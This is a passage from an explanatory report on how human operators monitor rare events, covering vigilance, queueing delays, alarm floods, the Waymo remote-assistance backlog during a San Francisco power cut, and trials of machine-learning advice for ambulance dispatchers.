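Lyu and colleagues use a medical advice line as an example of a job where this matters, and an ambulance centre is similar. A dispatcher who rarely learns how her calls turned out might gradually treat milder symptoms as urgent during a quiet month. But most dispatchers hear about wasted trips and rarely about misses. This one-sided feedback should make them stricter about what counts as urgent, perhaps more so than full feedback would. None of these experiments tested one-sided feedback, so this is only a guess.

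### Automation that rarely fails

When a system nearly always runs itself, the rare events are its own failures. These are harder to deal with than a rare knife in a bag, because the supervisor must also take over the work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) describes the "lumberjack effect", found in a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues and named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. As automation does more, people have less work and routine performance improves, but they understand the situation less well and do worse when they have to take over.

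Researchers are now studying what goes wrong before the failure. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) uses eye movements during a supervisory task to distinguish disengagement from reduced vigilance. The difference matters because a short rest may help someone who is tired but may do little for someone who has decided that the system doesn't need watching.

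*How Can I Trust You* (2025), a study of drivers, started from the hypothesis that people monitor automation much more closely as soon as it fails, then slowly relax while it works well again. If so, people who supervise the most reliable systems get the fewest reminders to watch them.

### What helps, and what it costs

Giving people more real events to find is the remedy with the longest record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was adding a burst of searches with many targets and feedback between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. The screeners in the 2013 study also did better during a set with many banned objects, and Hopkin reports in *Baggage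 Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement continued when such objects became rare again.

Practice bursts also increase false alarms, as the 2007 experiments found. Suppose a burst makes an operator in the 1% stream flag 5% of harmless events instead of 1%. On the first section's figures, she raises about 23 more false alarms for each extra real event she finds. This is worthwhile if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is nine times as bad. Managers should therefore decide which threshold they want before arranging the practice.

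Schwark and colleagues gave people false feedback, telling them that they had missed targets when they had not. People then detected more targets but also raised more false alarms. Lyu and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, since people stop believing information they know to be unreliable.

Inserting test events into ordinary work keeps up the effect of practice and shows managers how much their staff are missing. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that scattered test searches with feedback reduced misses in a letter-search task. But when people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind grew with how often it appeared in the tests, so practice at finding one did not help much with the other. This is a serious weakness for control rooms, where the most dangerous event may be one that nobody thought to include in the tests.

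Test events also take time, and staff must not be able to recognise them. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and records for their 100 mammograms and keep the false results out of the hospital's files. No radiologist in the clinic reported spotting one. A dispatch centre would have to stop each test before a crew left, which is easy for a simulated sensor alarm and much harder for a telephone call.

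Breaks counter the vigilance decrement. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second breaks every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in both detection and speed. Rotation gives each operator a similar rest without leaving the screen unattended, but the person who takes over may not know what has been happening, and a fault can develop during the handover. Neither breaks nor rotation makes real events more common, so there is little reason to expect a rested operator to abandon a strict threshold for reporting them.

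A second reader adds evidence, which practice bursts don't. If two radiologists each miss 30% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy cases, as in the clinic, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will miss only 9% of cancers when either of them can flag a case, but they will also flag 36% of healthy cases. Their joint d′ is about 1.7, compared with 1.4 for one reader, so they discriminate better as well as having a lower threshold. In a stream of 10,000 cases with 100 cancers, however, each extra cancer they find comes with about 75 extra false alarms. If both must agree before anyone acts, they flag just 4% of healthy cases but miss 51% of cancers.

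Real pairs will gain less than this, because both readers find the same cases difficult and both know that cancer is rare. Kunar and colleagues (2021) still found that double reading reduces misses when targets are rare, although the pairs who searched together in 2007 gained nothing. Two people working side by side may share a mistake that they would not both have made alone. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases were no better than double screening at improving cancer detection. A centre with enough staff for a second reader may therefore gain little from test events, except a way to measure its misses. A smaller centre with one person on duty at night cannot have a second reader for every event, and would have to save the second opinion for the events it most fears missing.

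## What happens when events arrive faster than they can be handled?

While an operator checks one event, any others that arrive have to wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long. It treats the operator as a "server" who handles events one at a time. An average of λ (lambda) events arrive each hour, and she can handle μ (mu) an hour if she works without a pause. Her utilisation, the share of her time that incoming work takes up, is λ/μ.

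In the simplest version, the average time an event spends in the system, from its arrival until she has finished with it, is:

1/(μ − λ)

The formula assumes that one operator handles events in order of arrival and that every event stays in line until it is handled. It also assumes that events arrive independently at a steady average rate. Handling times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones, and not to depend on how many events are waiting. The formula gives a long-run average and works only if the average arrival rate, λ, is smaller than the average handling rate, μ.

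Suppose every event needs a check, and checks average 2 minutes, so μ is 30 an hour.

| Events per hour | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 14 |
| 33 | 110% | No limit | Grows by 3 an hour |

At 24 events an hour, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet the average event spends 10 minutes in the system, including a two-minute check. This happens because events come in bunches and she can't use quiet spells to work ahead. At 28 an hour, that average triples to 30 minutes. At 33 an hour, about 24 events are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and a new one will wait about 48 minutes.

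The figure for 28 events an hour overstates the wait during a single shift that starts with no line, because this close to full capacity the line takes more than a day to reach its long-run length. But daily averages can hide an overload. A centre that normally gets 24 events an hour might get 33 an hour for three hours one evening. That leaves about nine extra events in the line, which take another hour and a half to clear.

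### When a check stops being worth making

In the earlier cost model, a check counted as 0.2 of a wasted trip. When other events are waiting, the check also delays them. Suppose each minute of delay adds an average of 0.05 per waiting event, on the same scale. That would be about right if one waiting event in seven is real and delaying a real one by a minute does a third as much harm as a wasted trip.

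For the alarm with a 15% chance of being real, the imperfect check saved 0.42 compared with dispatching at once. But the check takes two minutes, which reduces that saving by 0.1 for each other event waiting. With four others waiting, the check is still barely worth making. With five, the operator should send a crew without checking, even though the alarm is just as likely to be real.

Counting only the events already in line understates the total delay. At 24 events an hour, a line of five takes about 50 minutes to clear because about 20 more arrive in that time. If she keeps checking every event, the extra two minutes delay those 20 as well, and the loss from the delay is about 2.5 instead of 0.5. She would have to consider how fast events are arriving as well as how many are waiting.

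She can keep up by dropping some of the checks. If 33 events arrive an hour and she can settle one in five at a glance, about 26 an hour need a check, and those take an average of about 17 minutes from arrival to the end of the check. The best checks to drop are the ones least likely to change her decision.

Sharing a line also helps. When two operators each have their own line of 24 events an hour, an event takes an average of 10 minutes, including the wait. If they share one line of 48 events an hour, the average falls to about 5.6 minutes, because neither operator sits idle while an event waits for the other.

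### How people differ from the model

The formula treats μ as fixed, but people slow down when they are tired and may hurry when they are busy. Near full capacity, even a small drop in speed causes much longer delays. If 24 events arrive an hour and an operator slows by 10%, from handling 30 an hour to 27, the average time from arrival to completion doubles from 10 to 20 minutes. Operators can also save time by checking fewer alarms, as the students in Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment did when they had an extra task. A centre's records would show this as faster handling, and might never include any extra misses.

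People also tend to stay with the event they are already handling. Kerstholt and colleagues (1996), in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, had people supervise four independent subsystems of a ship. When a subsystem deviated from normal, they had to request more information to diagnose the cause before they could choose the right correction. The researchers varied how many disturbances occurred at once and how often they occurred in each subsystem. In general, people stopped monitoring the other subsystems while they diagnosed a fault, a pattern researchers call "cognitive lockup".

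The risk of staying with one fault until it is diagnosed depends on how often a second fault arrives. If a system has four subsystems and the other three together produce a fault every two hours on average, the chance of one arriving during a two-minute diagnosis is less than 2%. If they produce one every 10 minutes, the chance is about 18%. Staying with the first fault also saves the operator from having to work out later where they left off.

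An operator should sometimes leave one fault unfinished to fix a more urgent one. Suppose she needs three more minutes to fix a fault that does 1 unit of harm a minute, and a second fault appears that does 2 units a minute and takes one minute to fix. If she finishes the first fault before starting the second, the total harm is 3 + 8 = 11. If she switches at once, it is 2 + 4 = 6, or 7 if she needs an extra minute to pick up the first fault again. But she can make this comparison only if she has noticed the second fault. If she has stopped monitoring, telling her to put urgent faults first won't help unless something also draws her attention to them.

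### One person and several vehicles

Engineers have used queueing models to work out how many vehicles one person can supervise. In Bertuccelli and Cummings' *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, one operator directs several drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs) and searches their images for targets. The drones reach new targets while she is still searching, so images pile up. In earlier simulated missions, the longer people searched an image, the less likely they were to find the target. Bertuccelli and Cummings suspected that people made more mistakes because they had to decide about a difficult image before moving on to the next.

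Their model therefore adds a third choice: put the image back in the queue and perhaps look again later. They simulated 100 ten-minute missions with a new target every 20, 30 or 40 seconds, and the simulated operator put an image back once a search exceeded a set limit. By their figures, an average search lasts roughly 30 seconds, so an operator who finished every search would fall steadily behind when targets arrived every 20 seconds and be busy about 75% of the time when they arrived every 40.

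They then tested the predictions on people. Putting images back in the line could improve accuracy and shorten searches, but people may need help to use the option well. Difficult images take longer and also produce more mistakes, so falling accuracy over time doesn't prove that a shorter search of the same image would have been more accurate. Returning an image also adds to the waiting work, and a second look at an unchanged image may reveal nothing new.

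A vehicle can also wait because its operator hasn't noticed that it needs her, even when she isn't busy. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had people manage four simulated armed drones with a list of targets to destroy in a limited time. They divided each drone's waiting time into three parts: while the operator dealt with that drone, while she dealt with another one, and while she had lost track of the situation. The third part was the largest. The simple queue leaves it out because its server starts on the next event at once. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the number of vehicles one person can supervise has a clear upper limit, because she has to keep up with events even when no vehicle needs a decision.

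The study also compared four levels of automated help. At the highest level, the computer acted unless the operator objected. This gave the best results on several measures, but drones destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. Operators performed worst with a display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to lighten them. They used it to try to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and the extra planning overwhelmed them.

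*A Workload Model for Designing & Staffing Future Transportation Network Operations* (Nneji, 2019) applies the same approach to railway and airline dispatchers, who manage trains and flights from an operations centre. Its simulator, SHADO, generates tasks at random, simulates dispatchers handling them and calculates the dispatchers' utilisation. It models ten features of the fleet and the centre, such as the number of vehicles, the degree of automation and the shift schedule. Fleet size affected dispatchers' workload and performance most, while shift schedules, environmental conditions and the dispatcher's strategy for choosing tasks affected them least.

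Nneji tested the simulator against data from freight railways, commuter railways and an airline. She also developed a tool for collecting dispatchers' estimates of how busy they were during a shift. Because the data came from real operations, the results are stronger evidence about workload than an experiment with students would be. The evidence about mistakes is weaker because the simulator predicts errors partly from an earlier study of human reliability. A manager could use the simulator with some confidence to predict whether adding ten trains would overload a desk, but with much less confidence to predict how many errors would follow.

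### Alarm floods

Process industries try to prevent overload by limiting how many alarms an operator receives. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. For the first 10 minutes after a major upset, it rates fewer than 10 alarms as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. ISA-18.2, the equivalent American standard, gives about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. It calls 10 or more alarms in 10 minutes an alarm flood.

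These figures come mainly from industrial experience and engineers' judgement. The British guide drew on a 1998 survey for the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, in which Bransby and Jenkinson studied alarm systems at working plants and asked operators about them. A survey like this shows which alarm rates operators find hard to cope with, but finding the rate at which they begin to miss events that matter would require an experiment that raised the alarm rate while keeping everything else the same.

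Under the queueing model, the limits look sensible if each check takes two minutes. Six alarms an hour would take up 20% of an operator's time and 12 an hour 40%, leaving time for other work and for bursts of alarms. Ten alarms in 10 minutes would take 20 minutes to check. The two operators at Milford Haven received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Even if they had shared the work equally, they would have needed more than four and a half hours to check them all.

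Averages are a poor guide to floods, however, because alarms from one fault arrive together. A plant could average six alarms an hour over a day, within the limit, and still send 100 of them in 15 minutes. The formula's assumption that events arrive independently is therefore false during a flood, when the plant is in most danger.

Operators may do better to treat a flood of alarms as a single event with one cause than to check each alarm in turn. Designers can help by grouping or suppressing alarms that always follow from the same fault. But an unrelated alarm, perhaps from a second fault, may then go unnoticed in the group. A limit on the number of alarms can also encourage managers to remove useful ones, because the count doesn't show what each alarm is for.

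### Ambulances held for calls not yet received

In an ambulance centre, calls queue for a dispatcher, and patients whose calls she has assessed queue for an ambulance. Dispatchers can shorten the first queue by working faster, but this doesn't increase the number of ambulances.

For *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Swedish dispatchers about what they do when ambulances run short. The dispatchers said they were responsible for people who had not called yet as well as for patients already waiting. They sometimes let less urgent cases exceed their target times so that an ambulance would be free for a life-threatening call. They also moved ambulances towards poorly covered areas by assigning them planned jobs that could be interrupted. When the only free ambulance was 30 minutes away, they had to decide whether to send it or wait for a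 nearer one that would soon be available.

In the earlier example, sending the last free ambulance added an expected loss of 2.7, because someone else might need it. Suppose the call has a 15% chance of being a real emergency. With that loss included, the expected loss is about 3.55 for dispatching at once, 1.38 for doing nothing, and 1.03 for the imperfect check. If each waiting call adds 0.1 to the expected loss from checking, as before, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss once four other calls are waiting.

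The Swedish dispatchers put patients below the highest priority who can't have an ambulance at once into an electronic queue, which some staff call the "waiting room". Staff, including nurses, contact these patients again and raise their priority if they have become worse. This can limit the damage from a wrong first judgement, provided that someone contacts the patient in time.

Rechecking waiting patients also takes time, and it takes more as the line grows. If each waiting patient needs a two-minute call every half hour, 10 patients take up 40 minutes of every hour. A dispatcher working alone would have only 20 minutes left for new calls, enough for 10 instead of 30. The simple queue doesn't have this effect because its events need no attention while they wait. Hill and colleagues warn that without enough staff to recheck them, waiting patients may become "invisible" and staff may notice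 too late that they have deteriorated.

The dispatchers found it especially stressful to have several urgent cases just below the top priority, because each needed a prompt response while the ambulances were busy with more serious calls. They also thought experience made them less likely to send too many ambulances at once and leave an area uncovered.

The interviews are good evidence of how dispatchers understand their work, but not of its results. All 13 dispatchers volunteered to be interviewed, worked for the same national provider, and spoke for about an hour at most. Hill and colleagues did not compare what they said with records of calls, waits or deaths. The study therefore can't show how often an ambulance held in reserve reached a patient it would otherwise have missed, or how often a waiting patient came to harm.

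### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also reports that a sudden rise in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

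Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic lights had failed by noon without causing its cars much trouble. At about 5 pm, the number of requests from the cars rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its taxi service. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times in the affected area. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the number doesn't measure the backlog.

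Later accounts gave the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 affected robotaxis, but according to Waymo's filing only 829 of its cars drove in the area during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once.

SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. City staff reported these telephone delays, but the explanation for the cars' delays comes from Waymo, and the news reports largely repeat it. The explanation is plausible, and Waymo had little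 to gain by inventing it, but nobody outside the company has published a log of the requests.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of February 2026, or about 43 cars per person. The assistants answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously, so this ratio means little unless we know how often the cars request help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven driverless-car companies disclosed this in a United States Senate inquiry.

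Such a large team can seem to have plenty of capacity just before it falls behind. Suppose 70 assistants share one queue and each request takes two minutes, so they can answer 2,100 an hour. When they are 90% busy, a request waits only about five seconds on average. If requests then rise to 110% of capacity, the queue grows by 210 an hour. A manager who watches only waiting times would get almost no warning. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which is a better signal than waiting times.

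One power cut caused the same uncertainty for hundreds of cars, so their requests were not independent. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre for the study of technology, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing a jam could require assistants to move particular cars first or several together. This is difficult when each car is handled as a separate request. A car that stops for safety also delays everyone behind it, even when the junction is safe.

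Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. Operations and software are hard to separate here, because the software determined how often the cars asked for help. Waymo says it chose its confirmation rules out of caution early in the service, and that they worked in smaller outages. When there were few cars and assistants were idle, an extra check added little work. The company kept much the same rules as the fleet grew, and they failed in a citywide outage.

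Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. The company can now tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, a manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the human check when many cars would ask for it at once. The change is right if the cars are nearly always correct at such junctions, but the 7,000 crossings don't prove that, because a person presumably confirmed some of them first.

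Waymo can't stop emergency services from calling, so the hotline needs a different solution. KQED reports that from July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds. Answering that quickly requires a lot of idle time. One person taking two-minute calls would have to be free about 94% of the time to answer 95% of them within 30 seconds. A shared team needs much less idle time per person, but it still needs some, as an ambulance service does.

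Advance instructions for power cuts also don't cover every event that can disrupt many cars at once. Several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The report mentions problems with crowds, congestion and flat batteries, but not a backlog of requests.

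## Does advice from a machine improve a dispatcher's decisions?

Two randomised trials in ambulance centres found that advice from a program improved dispatchers' decisions modestly at best. Such a program may analyse a call and flag a likely cardiac arrest, or rank waiting patients by risk. The dispatcher has usually spoken to the caller, or to the nurse who did, so she can combine the program's advice with her own judgement. If she combines them well, her decisions should be at least as good as those that she or the program would make alone. In laboratory experiments, people advised by a program usually fall short of that standard.

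### The person and the detector as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an operator and an automatic alarm as a single signal detection system. The operator receives the alarm's output, then looks at the data and confirms or rejects that output. Sorkin and Woods showed that the best alarm threshold for the pair is not the one that gives the alarm the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own, which is the one designers usually choose. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator monitors the process, so they recommended choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

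When an operator doesn't have time to check every alarm, a stricter threshold can help her catch more real events. In 10,000 events, the detector from the first section raises 585 alarms and flags 90 of the 100 real events. If the operator can check only 200 of those alarms and can't tell in advance which are real, she reaches about 31 real events. With a stricter threshold, the detector would raise only 200 alarms, 75 of them real, and she could check them all.

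| Detector's threshold | Alarms | Real events she checks with time for every alarm | Real events she checks with time for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 585 | 90 | 31 |
| Strict | 200 | 75 | 75 |

The loose threshold is better on a quiet night and much worse on a busy one.

Wickens and Colcombe cite another result from Sorkin and Woods: a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the alarm gives relatively few false alarms. But the student pilots in their own experiment did better with the alarm that gave more false alarms, probably because about half of the aircraft were on a conflict course. With conflicts that common, that alarm flagged 47% of the harmless aircraft but was still right 72% of the time when it sounded, far more often than most alarms for rare emergencies.

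### How far to shift after an alarm or a silence

In Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 contingent criterion (or threshold) model, a good operator requires less evidence of her own that something is wrong after an alarm, and more when the alarm is silent.

The size of the shift follows from the formula for the best threshold in the second section, (1 − p)/p × F/M. After an alarm, p is the PPV, and after silence it is one minus the NPV. In the stream where 1% of events are real and a miss is nine times as bad as a wasted trip, the thresholds are:

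| What the detector did | Chance that the event is real | How many times as likely her own evidence must be if the event is real |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1% | 11 |
| Alarm | 15% | 0.6 |
| Silence | 0.1% | 105 |

The dispatcher should send a crew after an alarm even if the caller's answers count slightly against an emergency. If the detector stays silent, she needs nearly ten times as much evidence of an emergency to send a crew as she would without a detector.

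*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives formulas for predicting how well a dispatcher and a detector will do together. Their combined hit rate is her hit rate after an alarm times the detector's hit rate, plus her hit rate after silence times the detector's miss rate. Their false alarm rate is calculated the same way. Even a dispatcher who is much worse than the detector can improve on it. Suppose her own judgement has a d′ of 2 and the detector's is 2.9. Alone, she would find 42 of the 100 real events and make about 138 wasted trips. The detector alone, at its own best threshold, would find 74 and cause about 111 wasted trips. Together they would find 81, with about 116 wasted trips.

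This calculation assumes that the dispatcher's evidence and the detector's are independent. If both rely on the caller's words, she would be counting the same evidence twice by using this calculation, and the best shifts would be smaller. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this by treating the two sources as partly correlated.

### What people do with a good aid

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how much of this benefit people obtain. In three experiments, participants judged whether pictures made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, with and without a computerised aid. The analysis covered 108 participants. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, saw its answer before each picture, and found out afterwards whether their own answer was right.

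| | Approximate share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% |
| Person with the aid | 90% |
| Copying the aid every time | 93% |
| Best threshold after each answer from the aid | 95% |

People's d′ rose by 0.54 when they had the aid but was still 0.69 below the best they could have achieved with its yes-or-no answers. They shifted their thresholds in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. They should have overruled the aid only when their own evidence favoured the other colour by at least about 13 to 1. On average, they overruled it at roughly 3 or 4 to 1. The first two figures come from the average hit and false alarm rates, and the last is an estimate from the gap in d′.

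If the dispatcher in the earlier example shifted only half as far as she should, she and the detector would together find about 65 real events with 62 wasted trips. With a miss counted as nine times as bad as a wasted trip, this would be slightly worse than letting the detector decide alone at its best threshold.

People may instead copy the aid on some trials and rely on their own eyes on others, an account that fits the experiments about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the threshold account, because the copying account fitted best when it assumed that people's rates of copying were spread evenly from never to always. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested both accounts on easier and harder tasks and found that a mixture of the two fitted best. The difference matters in practice because a dispatcher who shifts her threshold overrules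 the program when her own evidence is strong, whereas one who copies it on random calls is just as likely to overrule it when her evidence is weak.

In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number for how strong its evidence was. Using it could have raised people's accuracy to about 96%, but they did no better than with the answer alone. Awarding points for correct answers didn't reliably help either. In a later experiment, Bartlett and McCarley changed how the aid displayed its answers, but this didn't change how much people depended on it (*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*).

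People seem to make the poorest use of the most reliable aids. According to *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people came close to the best possible performance with an aid barely better than chance but fell far short of it with a highly reliable one. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that compared aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability, explains this pattern. It is best to ignore a worthless aid, so people who neglect every aid look efficient with that one. They still performed better with the more reliable aids.

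*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) report the same inefficiency in more realistic tasks. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and a machine do, so the inefficiency doesn't seem to come from a general inability to combine two opinions. Perhaps this is because two people can tell from each other's manner how sure they are.

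### Automation bias

These experiments seem to contradict the more familiar worry about automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. This bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to miss a real event because the machine gave no alert. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues of mammogram-reading software as a case where people may do worse with an aid than without one. Wickens and Colcombe report that people may keep relying on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

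People may underuse excellent aids and overuse poor ones because they give every aid about the same moderate weight. But that would not explain why people in the 2021 study used a nearly worthless aid so well. Workload may also matter, because a busy person has more reason to let the machine decide. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had nothing else to do.

Whether a dispatcher is right to follow or overrule a machine depends on how often the machine is correct on the calls where the two disagree, so overruling it does not necessarily show good judgement, nor following it bias.

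### How well dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest alone

Cardiac arrest is a good test of machine advice because dispatchers miss many arrests, and a dispatcher who recognises one quickly can tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before the ambulance arrives. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 systematic review in which dispatchers recognised 79% of arrests, with a range from 46% to 98%. These rates mean little without false alarm rates, but 20 of the 26 studies of dispatch protocols and quality programmes that the paper reviews measured only the share of real arrests that dispatchers recognised.

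The most common obstacle to recognizing a cardiac arrest is the patient's breathing. In 30% to 60% of arrests the patient gasps, which doctors call agonal breathing. Callers describe this as snoring or weak breathing, and both callers and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing. Some patients also seem to be having a seizure. Dispatchers have more trouble when the caller is not with the patient or speaks the language poorly.

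Experience seems to help, but it accumulates slowly. In one of the studies, dispatchers who had handled more than four arrests in six years recognised more of them.

### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen as they happened. Every second, it estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest from the call so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, the program could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert, but if she followed it, she had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

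From September 2018 to December 2019, a computer showed the alert for a random half of 5,242 flagged calls and hid it for the rest. Blomberg and colleagues then excluded the 4,283 false alerts and some real cardiac arrests, such as those in which someone had begun CPR before the call, leaving 654 arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests that dispatchers recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
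| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = 0.15 for recognition). Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. The alert may therefore have had no effect, or it may have helped dispatchers recognise most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

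Recognition was so high because the trial included only arrests that the program had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls the program processed. This implies that they recognised only about 57% of the arrests left out of the trial's analysis, either because the program missed them or because the researchers excluded them. The program seems to have flagged mainly the arrests that dispatchers also found easy to recognise.

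A 2023 study by Blomberg and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), supports this. The program tended to miss arrests when callers gave misleading descriptions, reported normal breathing or had language difficulties. Much the same things mislead dispatchers. This overlap, which Sorkin and Woods had in mind, limits how much any program can add if it works only from the words of the call.

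### Was the program better than the dispatchers?

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the program surpassed human recognition. It had a higher hit rate, but it also raised far more false alarms:

| | Program | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| False alarm rate | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| PPV | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The program's higher hit rate doesn't show that it was better than the dispatchers at telling arrests from other calls. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the dispatchers were better at this (d′ of about 3.4, against about 3.0 for the program) but demanded more evidence. At the program's false alarm rate, they would have recognised about 93% of arrests. This estimate is rough because it depends on the exact shape of the curves and because dispatchers saw the alert during some of these calls. The program had a clearer advantage in speed, as its alert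 came on average about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, displayed or hidden, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, a rise of 2.7%. Those extra ambulances are fewer than the false alerts because dispatchers had already given most of the patients with false alerts a full emergency response.

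That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, so full compliance would be worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a needless ambulance. It may well be, since the caller gets no CPR instructions if the dispatcher misses the arrest. But the estimate leaves out the physician-staffed vehicles that the protocol also required, which are probably scarcer.

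The trial provides little evidence about automation bias. Blomberg and colleagues left false alerts out of the main analysis, so their results don't show whether alerts led dispatchers to mistake other calls for arrests. They also couldn't test whether dispatchers came to rely on the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no arrest. The computer hid half the alerts and the servers missed a quarter of all calls, so the absence of an alert was weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence in routine use, and dispatchers might then be slower to suspect an arrest that the program had missed.

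### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The second trial, called MADLAD, tested advice on who should get the next ambulance. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024. A second centre, in Västmanland, joined for the last six months. The trial covered situations in which at least two adults were waiting for a non-emergency ambulance when one became free. The dispatcher first excluded situations where something other than medical risk should determine who went first, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. The dispatcher then selected the patients on screen and pressed a button, and the computer randomly showed or withheld the program's advice.

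The program estimated each patient's risk from the nurses' notes, the answers to their questions and details such as age. When the computer showed the advice, it marked the highest-risk patient in red if the program was confident and in orange if it was not. With or without the advice, the dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls.

Spangler and colleagues judged the decisions using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse, temperature and consciousness. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score turned out to be highest or tied for highest. The test was fair because they had not trained the program to predict that score.

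| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with advice | 68.3% |
| Estimate if dispatchers had always followed the advice | 72.2% |

Dispatchers without advice were only about 7 points better than chance, which shows how hard it is to rank these patients by telephone. The advice nearly doubled that margin. Dispatchers with advice also decided faster, taking a median of 96 seconds from pressing the button to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without it. Spangler and colleagues had not planned the speed analysis in advance.

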